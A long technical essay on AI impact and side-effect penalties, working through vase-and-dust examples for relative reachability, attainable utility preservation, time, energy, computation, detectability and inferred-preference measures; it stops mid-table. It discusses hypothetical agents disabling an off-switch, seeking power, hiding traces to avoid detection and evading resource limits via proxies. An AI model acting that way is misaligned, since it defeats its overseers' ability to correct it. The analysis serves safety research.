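A simple test of neutrality uses the robot that has to cross a room. This time the room contains one vase and three marks in the dust on the floor. The robot can break the vase or disturb a mark, but nobody can undo either change. The vase and each mark can change only once, so the room has $2^4 = 16$ possible states. Every state has equal weight, the robot's own position doesn't count, and the baseline is the room as it would be if the robot had never acted.

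From the baseline, the robot could reach all 16 states. The straight path breaks the vase and disturbs one mark. Two facts can still change, so the robot can reach $2^2 = 4$ states and the penalty is $12/16 = 0.75$. The detour spares the vase but disturbs all three marks. Only one fact can still change, so the robot can reach 2 states and the penalty is $14/16 = 0.875$.

| | Straight path | Detour |
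|---|---|---|
| What changes | Vase and one mark | Three marks |
| States still reachable, of 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Penalty | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Penalty if the dust isn't on the list | 0.5 | 0 |

Relative reachability therefore gives a lower penalty for breaking the vase than for going round it. The straight path also scored higher before the penalty, 45 points against 43, so no value of $\lambda$ will make the robot take the detour. If the designer describes the same room without the dust, there are only two states, and the penalties are 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0 for the detour. The robot then goes round the vase whenever $\lambda$ is above 4.

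In this kind of world, $k$ irreversible changes have a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$, whatever they are, so each change adds less than the one before. If both routes disturbed 30 marks, breaking the vase would add only about $5 \times 10^{-10}$ to the penalty. To make that outweigh the 2 points the robot saves by going straight, $\lambda$ would have to be over four billion, and the robot would then not cross the room at all. This is the same problem as with the air molecules, but with far fewer particles. The stepwise baseline doesn't help, because if the robot makes the changes one at a time, the separate penalties add up to the same total.

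Turner had criticised relative reachability for needing a sensible description of the world's states, but attainable utility preservation can have the same weakness. With eight auxiliary goals, two for each of the four facts (one for changing it and one for leaving it alone), each disturbed mark makes one goal unattainable, and so does the broken vase. If each route counts as a single action, the straight path loses two of the eight goals and the detour loses three, so the scaled penalties are 0.25 and 0.375. The robot takes the straight path because its penalty is lower, and breaks the vase again.

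Turner's thesis observes that breaking a vase interferes with every objective involving vases. How much this adds to the penalty depends on how many such objectives are on the list. A designer could add three more goals that need the vase intact, such as holding flowers, carrying water and decorating a shelf. The straight path then loses five goals out of eleven, the detour still loses three, and the robot spares the vase for any $\lambda$ between 11 and about 157. But the designer would be adding these goals because people use vases for these things. Someone who didn't know what people do could just as well add three goals about the first dust mark.

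### Is a choice of goals a description of the world?

Filan made this objection in general terms when Turner asked whether attainable utilities dealt with Filan's worry about representation. He replied that the distribution over goals effectively defines a representation. If that representation differs too much from the one people care about, either the agent can't do anything realistic without a large penalty, or the penalty fails to prevent the harm people want to avoid.

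Turner answered that representation seems to be a problem only because people are confused about what impact is. In his view, impact happens to agents, not to the world itself, and a separate "effect", such as a broken vase, is only a fuzzy mental construct.

Krakovna did not see how this helped with butterfly effects. Any reasonable description distinguishes a future in which one person is born from one in which somebody else is. People overlook such effects because they can't predict them, and a better representation of the world wouldn't remove the effects.

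Turner's position is strongest for changes that affect nearly every goal in the same way. In another of his examples, an agent predicts a 95% chance that a person is about to switch it off. It has three auxiliary goals, each to stand in a different square. It can achieve none of them if it is off, and any of them if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch therefore changes each attainable utility by 0.95, so the average change is also 0.95. A designer could replace the squares with goals about vases, dust or single pixels, and weight them in any way, and the average would still be 0.95 as long as the agent could fully achieve each goal if it stayed on and would score zero if it were off.

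The vase and the dust marks are different because each affects only some of the goals. The penalty then depends on how many goals of each kind the designer included and how much weight each gets, as Filan said. Most of the accidents that first motivated side-effect penalties are like this. Armstrong gave a similar case with a bucket of water. One commenter took his point to be that a neutral measure can't detect whether the water has sentimental value to somebody. If the auxiliary goals include that person's attachment to the water, the measure is no longer neutral.

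Turner's argument gives good reason to expect a neutral measure to detect large shifts in an agent's power, but little reason to expect it to protect a vase. In a later review of his post, Turner wrote that he now saw power-seeking as the worst part of goal-directed behaviour. An agent would have reason to harm people mostly because doing so could make it more able to achieve its own goals, and a penalty on gaining power would remove that reason without any knowledge of human values. He thought there was probably an equation that would do this, but he was not sure.

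Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* later used attainable utilities as one safeguard among several. It combines five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The low-impact objective extends Turner's measure to agents that have only beliefs about the state of the world. A separate objective protects the off-switch, so the impact penalty doesn't have to protect it alone.

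### Turner's doubts about reward

Turner also came to doubt an assumption behind the approach, that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goals. In a note he later added at the top of *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he calls this a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. Reward changes the network that produced the behaviour during training, but the finished system need not be trying to get reward. Turner compares reward to a learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes a network.

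The formulas still describe what an agent would do if it maximised the penalised reward, but a designer who subtracts the penalty during training can't assume that the result is such an agent. Hubinger had similarly warned that a model might come out of training with an objective of its own. A network that walks round vases after being penalised for breaking them in training might have learned to avoid vases, or shiny objects, without ever estimating what else it could still achieve.

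## Measuring time, energy or another single quantity

Measures of ability average over a long list of states or goals, so someone has to decide what goes on the list and how much each item counts. A designer could avoid the list by penalising a single quantity whose definition doesn't mention people, such as time or energy. Linda Linsefors thought a value-neutral impact measure was almost impossible, and proposed penalising time instead to limit how hard an AI optimises.

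A time penalty could apply to how long the agent works, how long it would take to restore what the agent changed, or how long the agent delays other goals. The choice matters in the vase example. Suppose each of the robot's steps takes a second, so the straight path takes 5 seconds and the detour takes 7. Suppose also that fetching a replacement vase from a storeroom takes 10 minutes.

### How long the agent works

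The robot in the original example already loses 1 point for each step, and that is the only reason it breaks the vase. If the designer charges it a further $c$ points per second, the straight path scores $45 - 5c$ and the detour $43 - 7c$. The straight path scores $2 + 2c$ more, so raising the charge only strengthens the robot's reason to break the vase. If $c$ is above 9, both paths score below zero and the robot stands still.

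A penalty on working time is better suited to stopping an AI from gaining power through long, laborious plans. Henage (2022), in *Laziness in AI*, starts from the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek money and computing power. Most people have goals too, but they don't try to take over the world, because they would rather be comfortable, so Henage suggests making the AI lazy. Half of its total score depends on keeping its work below a set level during the first hour, a quarter on doing so during the second, an eighth during the third, and so on. An AI that stays below that level for the first three hours has secured 87.5% of the score.

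This schedule delays hard work more than it prevents it. The penalty for an hour of hard work is 0.5 at the start but only 1/128, about 0.008, in the seventh hour. If seizing a factory takes one hour of hard work and is worth 0.01 to the AI, the AI will wait at least six hours before seizing it. The AI can also work below the set level indefinitely without a penalty, so it could still smash a vase, which takes very little effort.

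EGI, a commenter on the post, wanted an AI that strongly prefers early rewards. Such an AI would have little reason to make long-term plots, and if it did betray its designers, it would do so too early to succeed. If rewards lose a tenth of their value each day, a reward 100 days away is worth about 0.003% of its full value. But impatience also gives a robot more reason to go straight through the vase. Another commenter, Garrett Baker, objected that a lazy AI couldn't do anything particularly complex or clever.

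A penalty on working time doesn't require the designer to compare different changes, because it ignores all of them. The designer still has to define when the agent is working. If only the agent's own running time counts, an agent that spends one second starting another program is penalized for one second, even if that program runs for years. The penalty also misses any harm that takes little time to cause, such as a fire started by dropping a lit match.

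### How long it would take to put things back

A penalty on restoration time gives the opposite result for the vase. At $k$ points per minute, the straight path scores $45 - 10k$, while the detour still scores 43 because it leaves nothing to restore. The robot takes the detour whenever $k$ is above 0.2, and it still crosses the room however large $k$ is.

A designer can also use measured restoration times to weight different kinds of damage, without judging what each is worth. In the room with carpet tiles, the straight path breaks the vase and scuffs five tiles, while the detour scuffs seven. If cleaning a tile takes one minute and restoring the vase takes ten, the vase counts as much as ten tiles, well above the ratio of about 2.33 needed for the robot to cross without breaking it. The straight path then scores $45 - 15k$ and the detour $43 - 7k$, so the robot takes the detour for any $k$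 between 0.25 and about 6.1.

This calculation works only because somebody has already decided to count the vase and the tiles. If air currents also counted, both routes would take forever to undo, because the air will never return to the paths it would have taken. The designer also has to specify how exact the restoration must be. Getting another vase of the same make takes ten minutes, but if it has to be the one that the owner's grandmother painted, the damage can't be undone.

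Even for a sensible list, restoration time is a poor measure of importance. If the robot wipes a shelf and the dust takes three months to settle again, the restoration time is about 130,000 minutes, the same as for 13,000 vases. Restoration time also can't rank changes that nobody can undo, such as crushing an ant and killing a person. And the penalty shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. An AI that could rebuild a town in a day would be penalized for only one day of restoration time if it flattened the town, even if nobody had wanted the town rebuilt.

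Discounting gets rid of the infinite times. Krakovna explained on AXRP that relative reachability can give a state $n$ steps away a value of $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. An agent that breaks a vase it could mend then still gets a penalty, because the states with an intact vase are further away than if it had gone around the vase. If $\gamma = 0.95$, a state that the agent could have reached immediately loses $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.40, in value when it is now ten steps away, and loses 1 when the agent can never reach it again.

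How large the loss is depends on how long a step lasts.

| Time needed to get the state back | Loss if a step is a minute | Loss if a step is a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 10 minutes | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 hour | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If each step lasts one second, breaking a vase that the robot could replace in ten minutes is penalized as heavily as destroying it for good. Choosing $\gamma$ and the step length therefore means choosing which delays count as serious.

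Discounted time puts every loss on the same scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't determine how many losses of each kind to count. When a state becomes ten steps away, the loss is 0.40 whether that state has an intact vase or a certain pattern of dust. If the list has many dust marks and one vase, the dust still dominates the average.

### How long other goals have to wait

A designer may care about delay because the agent's present goal is probably not quite right. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner considers an agent that starts with an imperfect goal and later learns its true one. The agent's best policy balances immediate reward against the ability to do a range of future tasks. If the robot's next task is to put flowers in water, breaking the vase delays it by ten minutes.

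Most of the robot's possible next tasks don't involve vases, and for these the detour is worse. Suppose a share $f$ of all possible next tasks needs a vase. The straight path delays every task by 5 seconds and the tasks that need a vase by another 600 seconds, so the average delay is $5 + 600f$ seconds. The detour delays every task by 7 seconds, so it causes less average delay only if $f$ is above 1/300.

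If one task in 100 needs a vase, the average delays are 11 seconds for the straight path and 7 for the detour, and a charge of between 0.5 and about 6.1 points per second makes the robot take the detour. If only one task in 1,000 needs a vase, the delays are 5.6 and 7 seconds, and no charge protects the vase. Seconds are a common unit for all the tasks, but the result depends on how many of the listed tasks need a vase, which can't be determined by measuring time.

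Some tasks become impossible, such as displaying the grandmother's vase, so the designer has to cap the delay that the measure counts. With a cap of one day, losing the vase forever counts as much as 144 ten-minute delays, and with a cap of one year, it counts as much as about 53,000.

These delays are also measured for the robot rather than its owner. Turner defended this substitution on AXRP, arguing that if people can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing, their losses are limited. He admitted that the two match only loosely, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person. A robot that works through the night may also treat a delay until morning as serious, even though its owner would sleep through it.

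### Energy

Jon Garcia, another commenter on Henage's post, suggested having an AI estimate how many joules each plan would take and avoid the plans that would take the most. In Garcia's example, an AI that values human smiles could speak kindly to everyone or wire everyone's facial muscles into permanent smiles. The wiring would take far more energy, so the AI would probably choose to speak kindly. Garcia did not guarantee that this would always work, and noted that it limits the AI's effort more directly than its effect on anyone else.

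In the vase example, penalizing energy use fails in the same way as penalizing working time. A robot that runs on 100 watts uses 500 joules on the straight path and 700 on the detour. Breaking the vase takes hardly any energy from the battery, because the robot only nudges the vase off its stand and gravity supplies most of the energy that breaks it.

A fixed limit on energy might still stop an AI from using up the world's resources. In *safe questions to ask an oracle*, the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, asked readers of the forum LessWrong what people could safely ask an AI that only answers questions. One reader suggested starting each question with the condition that the AI consume no more than 100 kilowatt-hours in total.

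The replies focused on the word "consume". Energy can't be created or destroyed, so the total is the same whatever the AI does. Energy also spreads outwards in every direction, so the rule has to specify which energy counts as the AI's. If it counts only electricity from the AI's own socket, the AI can set fire to a forest using only enough electricity to make a spark. If it counts all the energy that flows differently because of the AI, a small change in the weather could use up the limit. Another reader had imagined asking the AI whether it would need more than $10^{27}$ atoms to add 1 and 1, then realised that it might say yes if it counted the Sun as its power source.

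Entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread out and become useless, and unlike energy, its total can change. But a mug of tea going cold produces hundreds of times as much entropy as a vase falling off a table. One reply in *safe questions to ask an oracle* argued that every simple rule about energy or entropy either leaves an obvious loophole or makes the AI responsible for a huge share of everything that happens after it acts. In the second case, the amount of energy or entropy would be a poor measure of how much harm the AI could do.

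Even with a perfect definition, an AI could do a great deal of harm with 100 kilowatt-hours. A human body uses about that much in six weeks, which is long enough for a person to start a riot or steal a company's secrets. Another reply pointed out that the AI could also spend the 100 kilowatt-hours building something else that does the work with its own energy and returns the answer. An energy limit removes the need to compare a vase with a carpet tile, but the designer still has to draw a boundary around the AI. The limit also gives no protection against acts that need very little energy, such as sending a message.

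### Computation

Computation is easier to define, because designers can count the operations a particular machine performs. Garcia also suggested penalising an AI for the computation it uses to make a plan. The AI would then prefer plans it can work out quickly, which people might find easier to understand and respond to than plans that took hours of search.

But caution takes computation too. A robot has to do more planning to find a way round the vase than to drive straight ahead, and more still to predict that the vase will break. A penalty on planning gives the robot a reason to skip both calculations.

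Some readers of *safe questions to ask an oracle* worried that enforcing the limit would take effort. An AI that must not exceed its budget may check that it hasn't, then check that check, and so on without end. Another reader answered that for many kinds of search, programmers can calculate the maximum number of steps in advance. A program that examines at most a million positions and uses at most a thousand operations on each can't use more than a billion operations, so it doesn't need to check whether it has stayed within that limit.

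A limit on computation could work well for an AI that only does calculations and has no other contact with the world. It restricts how the AI finds its answer and prevents it from taking over other computers to think for longer. The answer could still have large effects once someone reads it, because the limit doesn't cover them. A short program can delete a hospital's records, and an ordinary laptop can perform a billion operations in less than a second. The designer also has to decide whose computation counts, because an AI could get other people's computers, or the people themselves, to do its thinking.

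### How much evidence the AI leaves behind

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed measuring an AI's impact by how hard it would be to tell that it had ever been on. They compared the AI to someone who lived in nineteenth-century London. If nobody today could tell from all the available evidence whether this person existed, the person probably had very little impact.

They imagine an ideal reasoner who examines the world some time later, perhaps after 50 years. With all the evidence, such a reasoner might always be able to detect the AI, however little it did. They therefore give the reasoner a random sample of the evidence and ask how large it must be:

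$$R = \min_{\rho} \left\{ \mathbb{E}'\!\left( \frac{P(g^{\rho} \mid X, b)}{P(g^{\rho} \mid \neg X, b)} \right) > 10 \ \text{ or } \ \mathbb{E}'\!\left( \frac{P(g^{\rho} \mid \neg X, b)}{P(g^{\rho} \mid X, b)} \right) > 10 \right\}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the evidence that the sample contains, $g^{\rho}$ is the sample and $b$ is background information. As before, $X$ means that the AI was switched on and $\neg X$ that it wasn't. Each fraction measures how much more likely the sample is in one case than in the other, and $\mathbb{E}'$ is the AI's estimate of the average. $R$ is the smallest share for which either average exceeds 10, a threshold that Armstrong and Levinstein call somewhat arbitrary.

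Suppose each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of "on" against "off" by 1.5. Six pieces are then enough to multiply the odds by more than 10. If each piece multiplies them by only 1.01, the reasoner needs 232. An AI that reorganised the world would leave traces almost everywhere, so a tiny sample would reveal that it was on. $R$ is therefore smallest for the AI with the largest impact, and subtracting $R$ from the reward would penalise that AI the least. The penalty would have to increase as $R$ falls, for example by using $1 - R$.

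This measure needs no list of important variables, because it weighs each piece of evidence by how well it distinguishes the two cases. It therefore protects a vase poorly. Suppose the owner's cat had a one in five chance of breaking the vase anyway. A broken vase is then only five times as likely if the robot smashed it as if the robot was never on, which is below the threshold. Wheel marks on the carpet are much stronger evidence, because they would almost never appear without a robot. A robot avoiding detection would clean up its wheel marks and leave the vase broken.

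So the measure misses harm that looks as if it would have happened anyway, and it penalises conspicuous but harmless changes. The designer also has to choose which evidence the reasoner samples. The result will depend mostly on air molecules if most of the evidence is the positions of single particles, whereas newspapers and public records cover what people thought worth recording.

Useful work is also easy to detect, since a clear answer from a box is strong evidence that something in the box is on. Armstrong and Levinstein consider adding a chatbot that answers if the AI is off. An answer would then be little evidence that the AI is on, but the AI's best policy would be to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more.

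One solution is to exempt one result from the penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a stock is chosen at random if the AI is off. A year later, the AI's designers announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares futures with the AI on and off, but only those in which the chosen stock did best. A random choice succeeds one time in 1,000. The AI can make success much more likely, but otherwise the world must look as it would after a lucky guess. This lets the AI be useful because its designers have specified one change they want, without having to list all the changes to avoid.

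### Comparing all possible futures at once

Armstrong and Levinstein also considered comparing the range of likely futures with the AI on and with it off. They expected an ordinary world to have many possible futures and a world under a powerful AI to have few, because the AI would steer towards the outcome that best met its goal. A single number could describe how different the two ranges are.

The standard choice, Kullback–Leibler divergence, doesn't work because it is infinite if some future is possible in the first case and impossible in the second. Every full description of a future includes whether the AI was on, so the penalty would be infinite even for an AI that did nothing.

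Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a related measure with an upper limit might work. One such measure adds up the squared differences between each future's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. If 1,000 futures are equally likely with the AI off, they contribute $1{,}000 \times (1/1{,}000)^2 = 0.001$. A harmless AI also leaves 1,000 equally likely futures, which all differ from the first 1,000 because they contain an AI that is on. They contribute another 0.001, for a total of 0.002. An AI that forces the world into a single future contributes 1, for a total of 1.001. The measure distinguishes the two AIs without any information about what people want.

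It would also give a score of only 0.002 to an AI that released a plague with 1,000 equally likely aftermaths. The number of futures depends on how finely the designer describes them. If the description includes every air molecule, the powerful AI's single future splits into an enormous number of slightly different ones, each with a tiny probability, and its contribution falls from 1 to almost 0. The designer therefore has to coarse-grain the world first, which requires choosing features, the choice that the single number was meant to avoid.

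### One auxiliary reward

Attainable utility preservation usually compares how well the agent could do on many auxiliary rewards, but a designer could use just one. When Turner first proposed the measure, he suggested using either the agent's survival or its task.

The auxiliary reward for survival is 1 while the agent is on and 0 once it is off. Turner saw this as a direct measure of the agent's power. It penalises disabling the off-switch as heavily as the three goals about standing in squares did, but breaking a vase changes the agent's chance of staying on only if somebody reacts. If there is a 30% chance that the owner would switch the robot off after finding the vase broken, the straight path scores $45 - 0.3\lambda$, and the robot takes the detour when $\lambda$ is above about 6.7. If the owner never finds out, or can no longer reach the switch, the penalty for breaking the vase is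 zero.

Survival also stops working as a measure of power once the agent is almost certain to survive. An agent that is already 99.99% certain to stay on can raise that probability by at most 0.0001, even if it takes over a continent. The designer also has to decide whether an agent survives if people switch it off but a copy keeps running on another computer.

Using the agent's own task as the auxiliary reward means telling it to do the task without becoming much more capable of it. On AXRP, Turner described penalizing an AI for greatly increasing its ability to pursue its main goal, but not for simply making widgets. A good argument for this is that an AI seeks power because power helps with its own goal, so a measure of its prospects on that goal should reflect the kinds of power it has a reason to seek.

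How well this works depends on the measure's time horizon. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 paperclips a day, and could make 50,000 a day after spending a week taking over the factory next door. With a one-day horizon, the takeover raises the AI's possible output from 1,000 paperclips to 50,000, for a scaled penalty of 49,000/1,000, or 49. With a one-year horizon, an AI that hasn't yet taken over the factory could do so in the first week and make about 17.9 million paperclips, while an AI that already has the factory could make 18.25 million. The penalty is only about 0.02, because the measure already counts the option of a takeover as part of what the AI can do.

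This measure can't protect the vase, because the robot's task is to cross the room, and it can do that in 5 seconds whether the vase is whole or broken. The task reward doesn't depend on the vase, so an auxiliary reward copied from it doesn't either. By 2021, Turner was also leaning against the view that penalties on an AI's reward could cleanly stop it from seeking power.

A third option is to use a single reward that a program generates, which Turner and others later tested in larger simulated worlds. This avoids weighting one auxiliary reward against another, but the reward still has to be defined using some description of the world. On AXRP, Filan raised the example of a gas, and Turner said the auxiliary reward should have the same format as the real task's reward, which probably means dividing the world into objects. Filan asked whether this choice of variables was the part of human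 values that a designer has to supply. Turner agreed, at least when the aim is to stop a robot from breaking things.

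## Adding a little information about human values

A designer can also give up strict neutrality. In a comment on *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), Krakovna wrote that an impact measure may use information about human preferences as long as it needs less than teaching an AI human values in general would.

Armstrong agreed, and in the post about the yellow lamp he had called the task "strictly easier" than writing a utility function that a powerful AI could safely maximise. People with opposed moral and political views disagree about the ideal world, but nearly all would tell a robot not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about air currents. One description of low impact therefore suits many value systems, and the designer doesn't have to find out which is right.

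Suppose a designer starts with 1,024 possible value systems, most of them not human, and 256 of them rank a vase above a draught. Identifying one person's exact values takes ten yes/no answers, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Learning only that the person's values are among the 256 takes two answers, because 256 is a quarter of 1,024 and each answer can halve the possibilities.

Adding a little information about human values makes the problem easier, but it is still hard. Armstrong also thought that deciding which effects count is much harder than the rest of designing an impact measure. Other researchers expected to get the formula right first and add this part later.

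### The bucket of water

Armstrong's post gives an example where some information about preferences is unavoidable. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and the fastest way is to kick a bucket of water standing at the edge into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. It might be ordinary water, water that somebody carefully mixed for an industrial process, or water from the last bath the owner's husband took before he died.

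If the owner cares only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the damage by dipping the bucket in the pool. If the salts matter, restoring them would take a lot of work, and if the original molecules matter, nobody could recover them. A neutral measure based only on the water gives the same penalty in all three cases. The task reward is also the same, so the robot makes the same choice each time, which is wrong in at least one case.

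Two commenters thought a neutral measure could do better. michaelcohen pointed out that if a salt mixture is expensive to remake, spilling it sets back every goal that needs the mixture, so a measure of attainable utility would penalize the spill more. Donald Hobson imagined that the water was meant for a nuclear reactor that would explode if the salts were wrong. A measure that followed the consequences far enough would detect the explosion.

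These replies work for the industrial water, because other things depend on it, but not for the bath water, which is useless except for remembering the husband. An AI might predict the widow's grief, but a measure that gives her grief more weight than any other change in somebody's brain already uses information about values.

Turner objected that the robot can walk round the bucket, which is true in the setup as described. Armstrong answered, as with the yellow lamp, that a robot that avoided every action some possible goal forbids would never do anything. Sometimes it has to kick the bucket, for example to reach a fire on the other side of the pool. Krakovna noted that a low $\lambda$ would let the robot do this, because it makes the task worth more than the bucket. But $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty, so it can't make one bucket matter more than another. She suggested doing that with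 weights on the states or goals in the measure.

### Where the information can enter

Measures of ability compare what an agent could achieve from each of two states, so a designer can put information about people into the description of the states, the list of goals, or the weights on those goals.

On AXRP, Krakovna said she wanted the coarsest description that still captures every difference people care about. If somebody prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, but it can leave out the positions of the vase's molecules. She hoped that an agent trained on household jobs would form suitable features by itself in the higher layers of its neural network, and that designers could define the auxiliary goals in terms of those features.

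She thought designers might not need separate weights if the description were good enough, though she wasn't sure. The room with one vase and three dust marks is a reason to doubt this. A robot that sweeps floors needs a feature for dust, and if every feature counts equally, the three marks outweigh the vase again.

Choosing which goals to list can have the same effect as choosing their weights. Four goals that all need the vase intact affect the penalty as much as one such goal with four times the weight. A designer who adds goals "for variety" is therefore also setting weights.

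### Reading preferences from a room

A designer doesn't have to supply all of this by hand. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have usually lived in a place before a robot arrives. If a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, the people there have probably been taking care not to break it.

Their algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in the room for $T$ steps. It scores each possible set of preferences $\theta$ by how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state $s_0$:

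$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(\text{past},\, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The robot adopts the $\theta$ with the highest score, adjusted for prior assumptions, and adds it to its task reward. The algorithm allows for Alice's mistakes by assuming she chooses almost at random between options she likes about equally and nearly always takes an option that is much better than the rest.

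Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and half of the quick routes go through the vase. If she didn't care about the vase, it would have survived with a probability of $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32. If she did care, it would almost certainly have survived. An intact vase is therefore about 32 times as likely if she cares. The carpet looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it, so the robot learns very little from it. The robot also learns very little from the air, because Alice couldn't have arranged the molecules even if she had wanted to. The method can therefore ignore air molecules without a designer having to list them as unimportant.

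The experiments still relied on a list of features that people had chosen. In the vase room, the designers gave the robot features for the number of broken vases, for standing on a carpet and for each door, along with a complete model of how the room works. The algorithm found only the weights for those features.

Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small gridworlds.

| Test world | Task reward only | Penalty for any change in the features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
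|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the direct path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A moving toy train that breaks if the robot steps on it | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A train that needs a new battery, which the task reward doesn't mention | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| A vase that was never near Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

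In the second world, the robot with the penalty on features broke the train on purpose, because a broken train stays in one place. In the fourth, both penalties discouraged the robot from using up a battery. The robot that inferred preferences concluded that Alice wanted the train to run, because one battery was already gone and the train was running.

The last row shows the method's main weakness. Alice had no opportunity to break that vase, so the robot couldn't infer her wishes from its survival. The robot did spare the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken it. But people also care about things they have never had to protect. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there despite what people do.

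The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been working. If the assumed time is too short, the robot learns little. If it is too long, the robot still learns what not to break, but it underestimates how much she wants apples, since she could have picked far more than two in 100 steps.

In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written features and the model of the world with learned ones. Their algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it. This takes the idea beyond gridworlds, though copying a skill is a different problem from working out what to leave alone.

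### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* starts from the reason why side effects matter at all, which is that people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. Breaking a vase would do no harm in a room that nobody would ever use again. The method therefore pays the agent for staying able to do the next task, whatever it turns out to be:

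$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is $i$. Each task is to reach one goal state, and $V_i(s)$ is $\gamma^n$ if that goal is $n$ steps from $s$, as in relative reachability. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1 - \gamma$ before that. $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter compared with the present one.

This reward alone would lead the agent to take sushi away from a customer, since someone might want that sushi later. To prevent this, the method compares the agent with a hypothetical agent that has done nothing so far, and gives the reward for a future task only if both could complete it. The customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gets no reward for tasks that need the sushi. In worlds without chance events, the method gives an agent the same incentives as relative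 reachability.

An exact version of the method avoided every side effect in the worlds small enough for it to handle. It ran out of memory in the largest world. There, a version that estimated the values with a neural network averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

In these experiments, $F$ gave every possible state the same probability of being the next goal. This neutral choice has the same fault as counting every state equally. In the room with one vase and three dust marks, suppose that a share $q$ of future tasks needs the vase, and that the rest each need one mark undisturbed, split equally among the three marks. The straight path breaks the vase and disturbs one mark, so the robot loses a share $q + (1-q)/3$ of its future tasks. The detour disturbs all three marks, so the robot loses $1 - q$.

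| Share of tasks that need the vase | Lost on the straight path | Lost on the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (all four objects equal) | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 93% | 10% |

If the vase has no special status, the robot breaks it. If 90% of the tasks need the vase, the robot takes the detour whenever the penalty for losing all its future tasks is between 2.4 and 430 points. Some penalty makes the robot take the detour as long as $q$, the share of tasks that need the vase, is above roughly 42%. The designer has to know that people use vases more than they use dust marks, but can be very wrong about how much more.

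The paper proposes learning $F$ from human feedback. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) shows how much $F$ matters, using a robot that sorts blocks into coloured regions. The robot's first task is to put block A in the red region, which requires moving a white block out of the way. A short-sighted planner puts the white block in the blue region, then has to move it again when the second task is to put block B there. A planner that estimates how much work likely future tasks will take puts the white block in the white region straight away. Nobody could tell that the blue region was a bad place for the white block without knowing which tasks were likely.

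### A goal that arrives later

Turner's *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* treats the same idea as a game in which the designer knows the true reward function and reveals it to the agent at a random time.

If the designer has a fixed probability $p$ of revealing the goal at each step, the agent's best policy before that is to maximise

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

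while discounting the future by an extra factor of $1 - p$ per step. $\mathcal{D}$ is the agent's probability distribution over what the true goal might be, and $\bar{R}$ is the average of those possible goals. $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the agent could achieve on goal $R$ starting from state $s$. When $p$ is small, the agent mostly pursues the average goal. When $p$ is large, it mostly keeps its options open.

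This explains why a penalty can protect a vase even when the average goal under $\mathcal{D}$ gives no reason to prefer it intact or broken. Suppose the true goal is equally likely to reward either state. An agent with an intact vase can still satisfy either goal, while an agent with a broken vase can satisfy only one. By the same reasoning, the penalty would protect a dust mark just as strongly, unless $\mathcal{D}$ gives more probability to goals about vases.

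The paper compares the game to a restaurant that prepares food before its customers arrive. The cook chops onions because many likely orders use them. If the cook instead thought every physically possible meal was equally likely, including inedible ones such as bowls of gravel, they would not know what to chop.

Turner and two colleagues tested attainable utility preservation by revealing the true goal after ten steps. Across 1,000 randomly generated goals, the penalised agent did better than an unpenalised one 78% of the time in a world with a box, but only 49% of the time in a world with a pedestrian. It did far better in both worlds when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect. Turner and his colleagues concede that $\mathcal{D}$ is hard to specify in practice, but see existing penalties as fairly insensitive to it. That insensitivity is plausible in a gridworld with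 one box, but it can fail when unimportant objects outnumber important ones, as in the dust marks example.

### Other people's prospects

The future-task method and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent itself can do. Turner has acknowledged that this misses distant harm, since breaking a vase on the other side of the planet would hardly affect the agent's own options. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure what others can expect instead. When their agent finishes, it receives

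$$\alpha_1 \times \text{its own reward} \;+\; \alpha_2 \times \sum_V P(V)\, V(s_{\text{end}})$$

apart from a discount on the second term. Each $V$ is a value function, which gives the total reward that somebody can expect from the state the agent leaves behind, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance between the agent and everyone else.

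In one experiment, two agents need the same key to enter a factory. The experimenters kept $\alpha_1$ at 1 and changed $\alpha_2$.

| $\alpha_2$ | What the first agent does | Its reward | The second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
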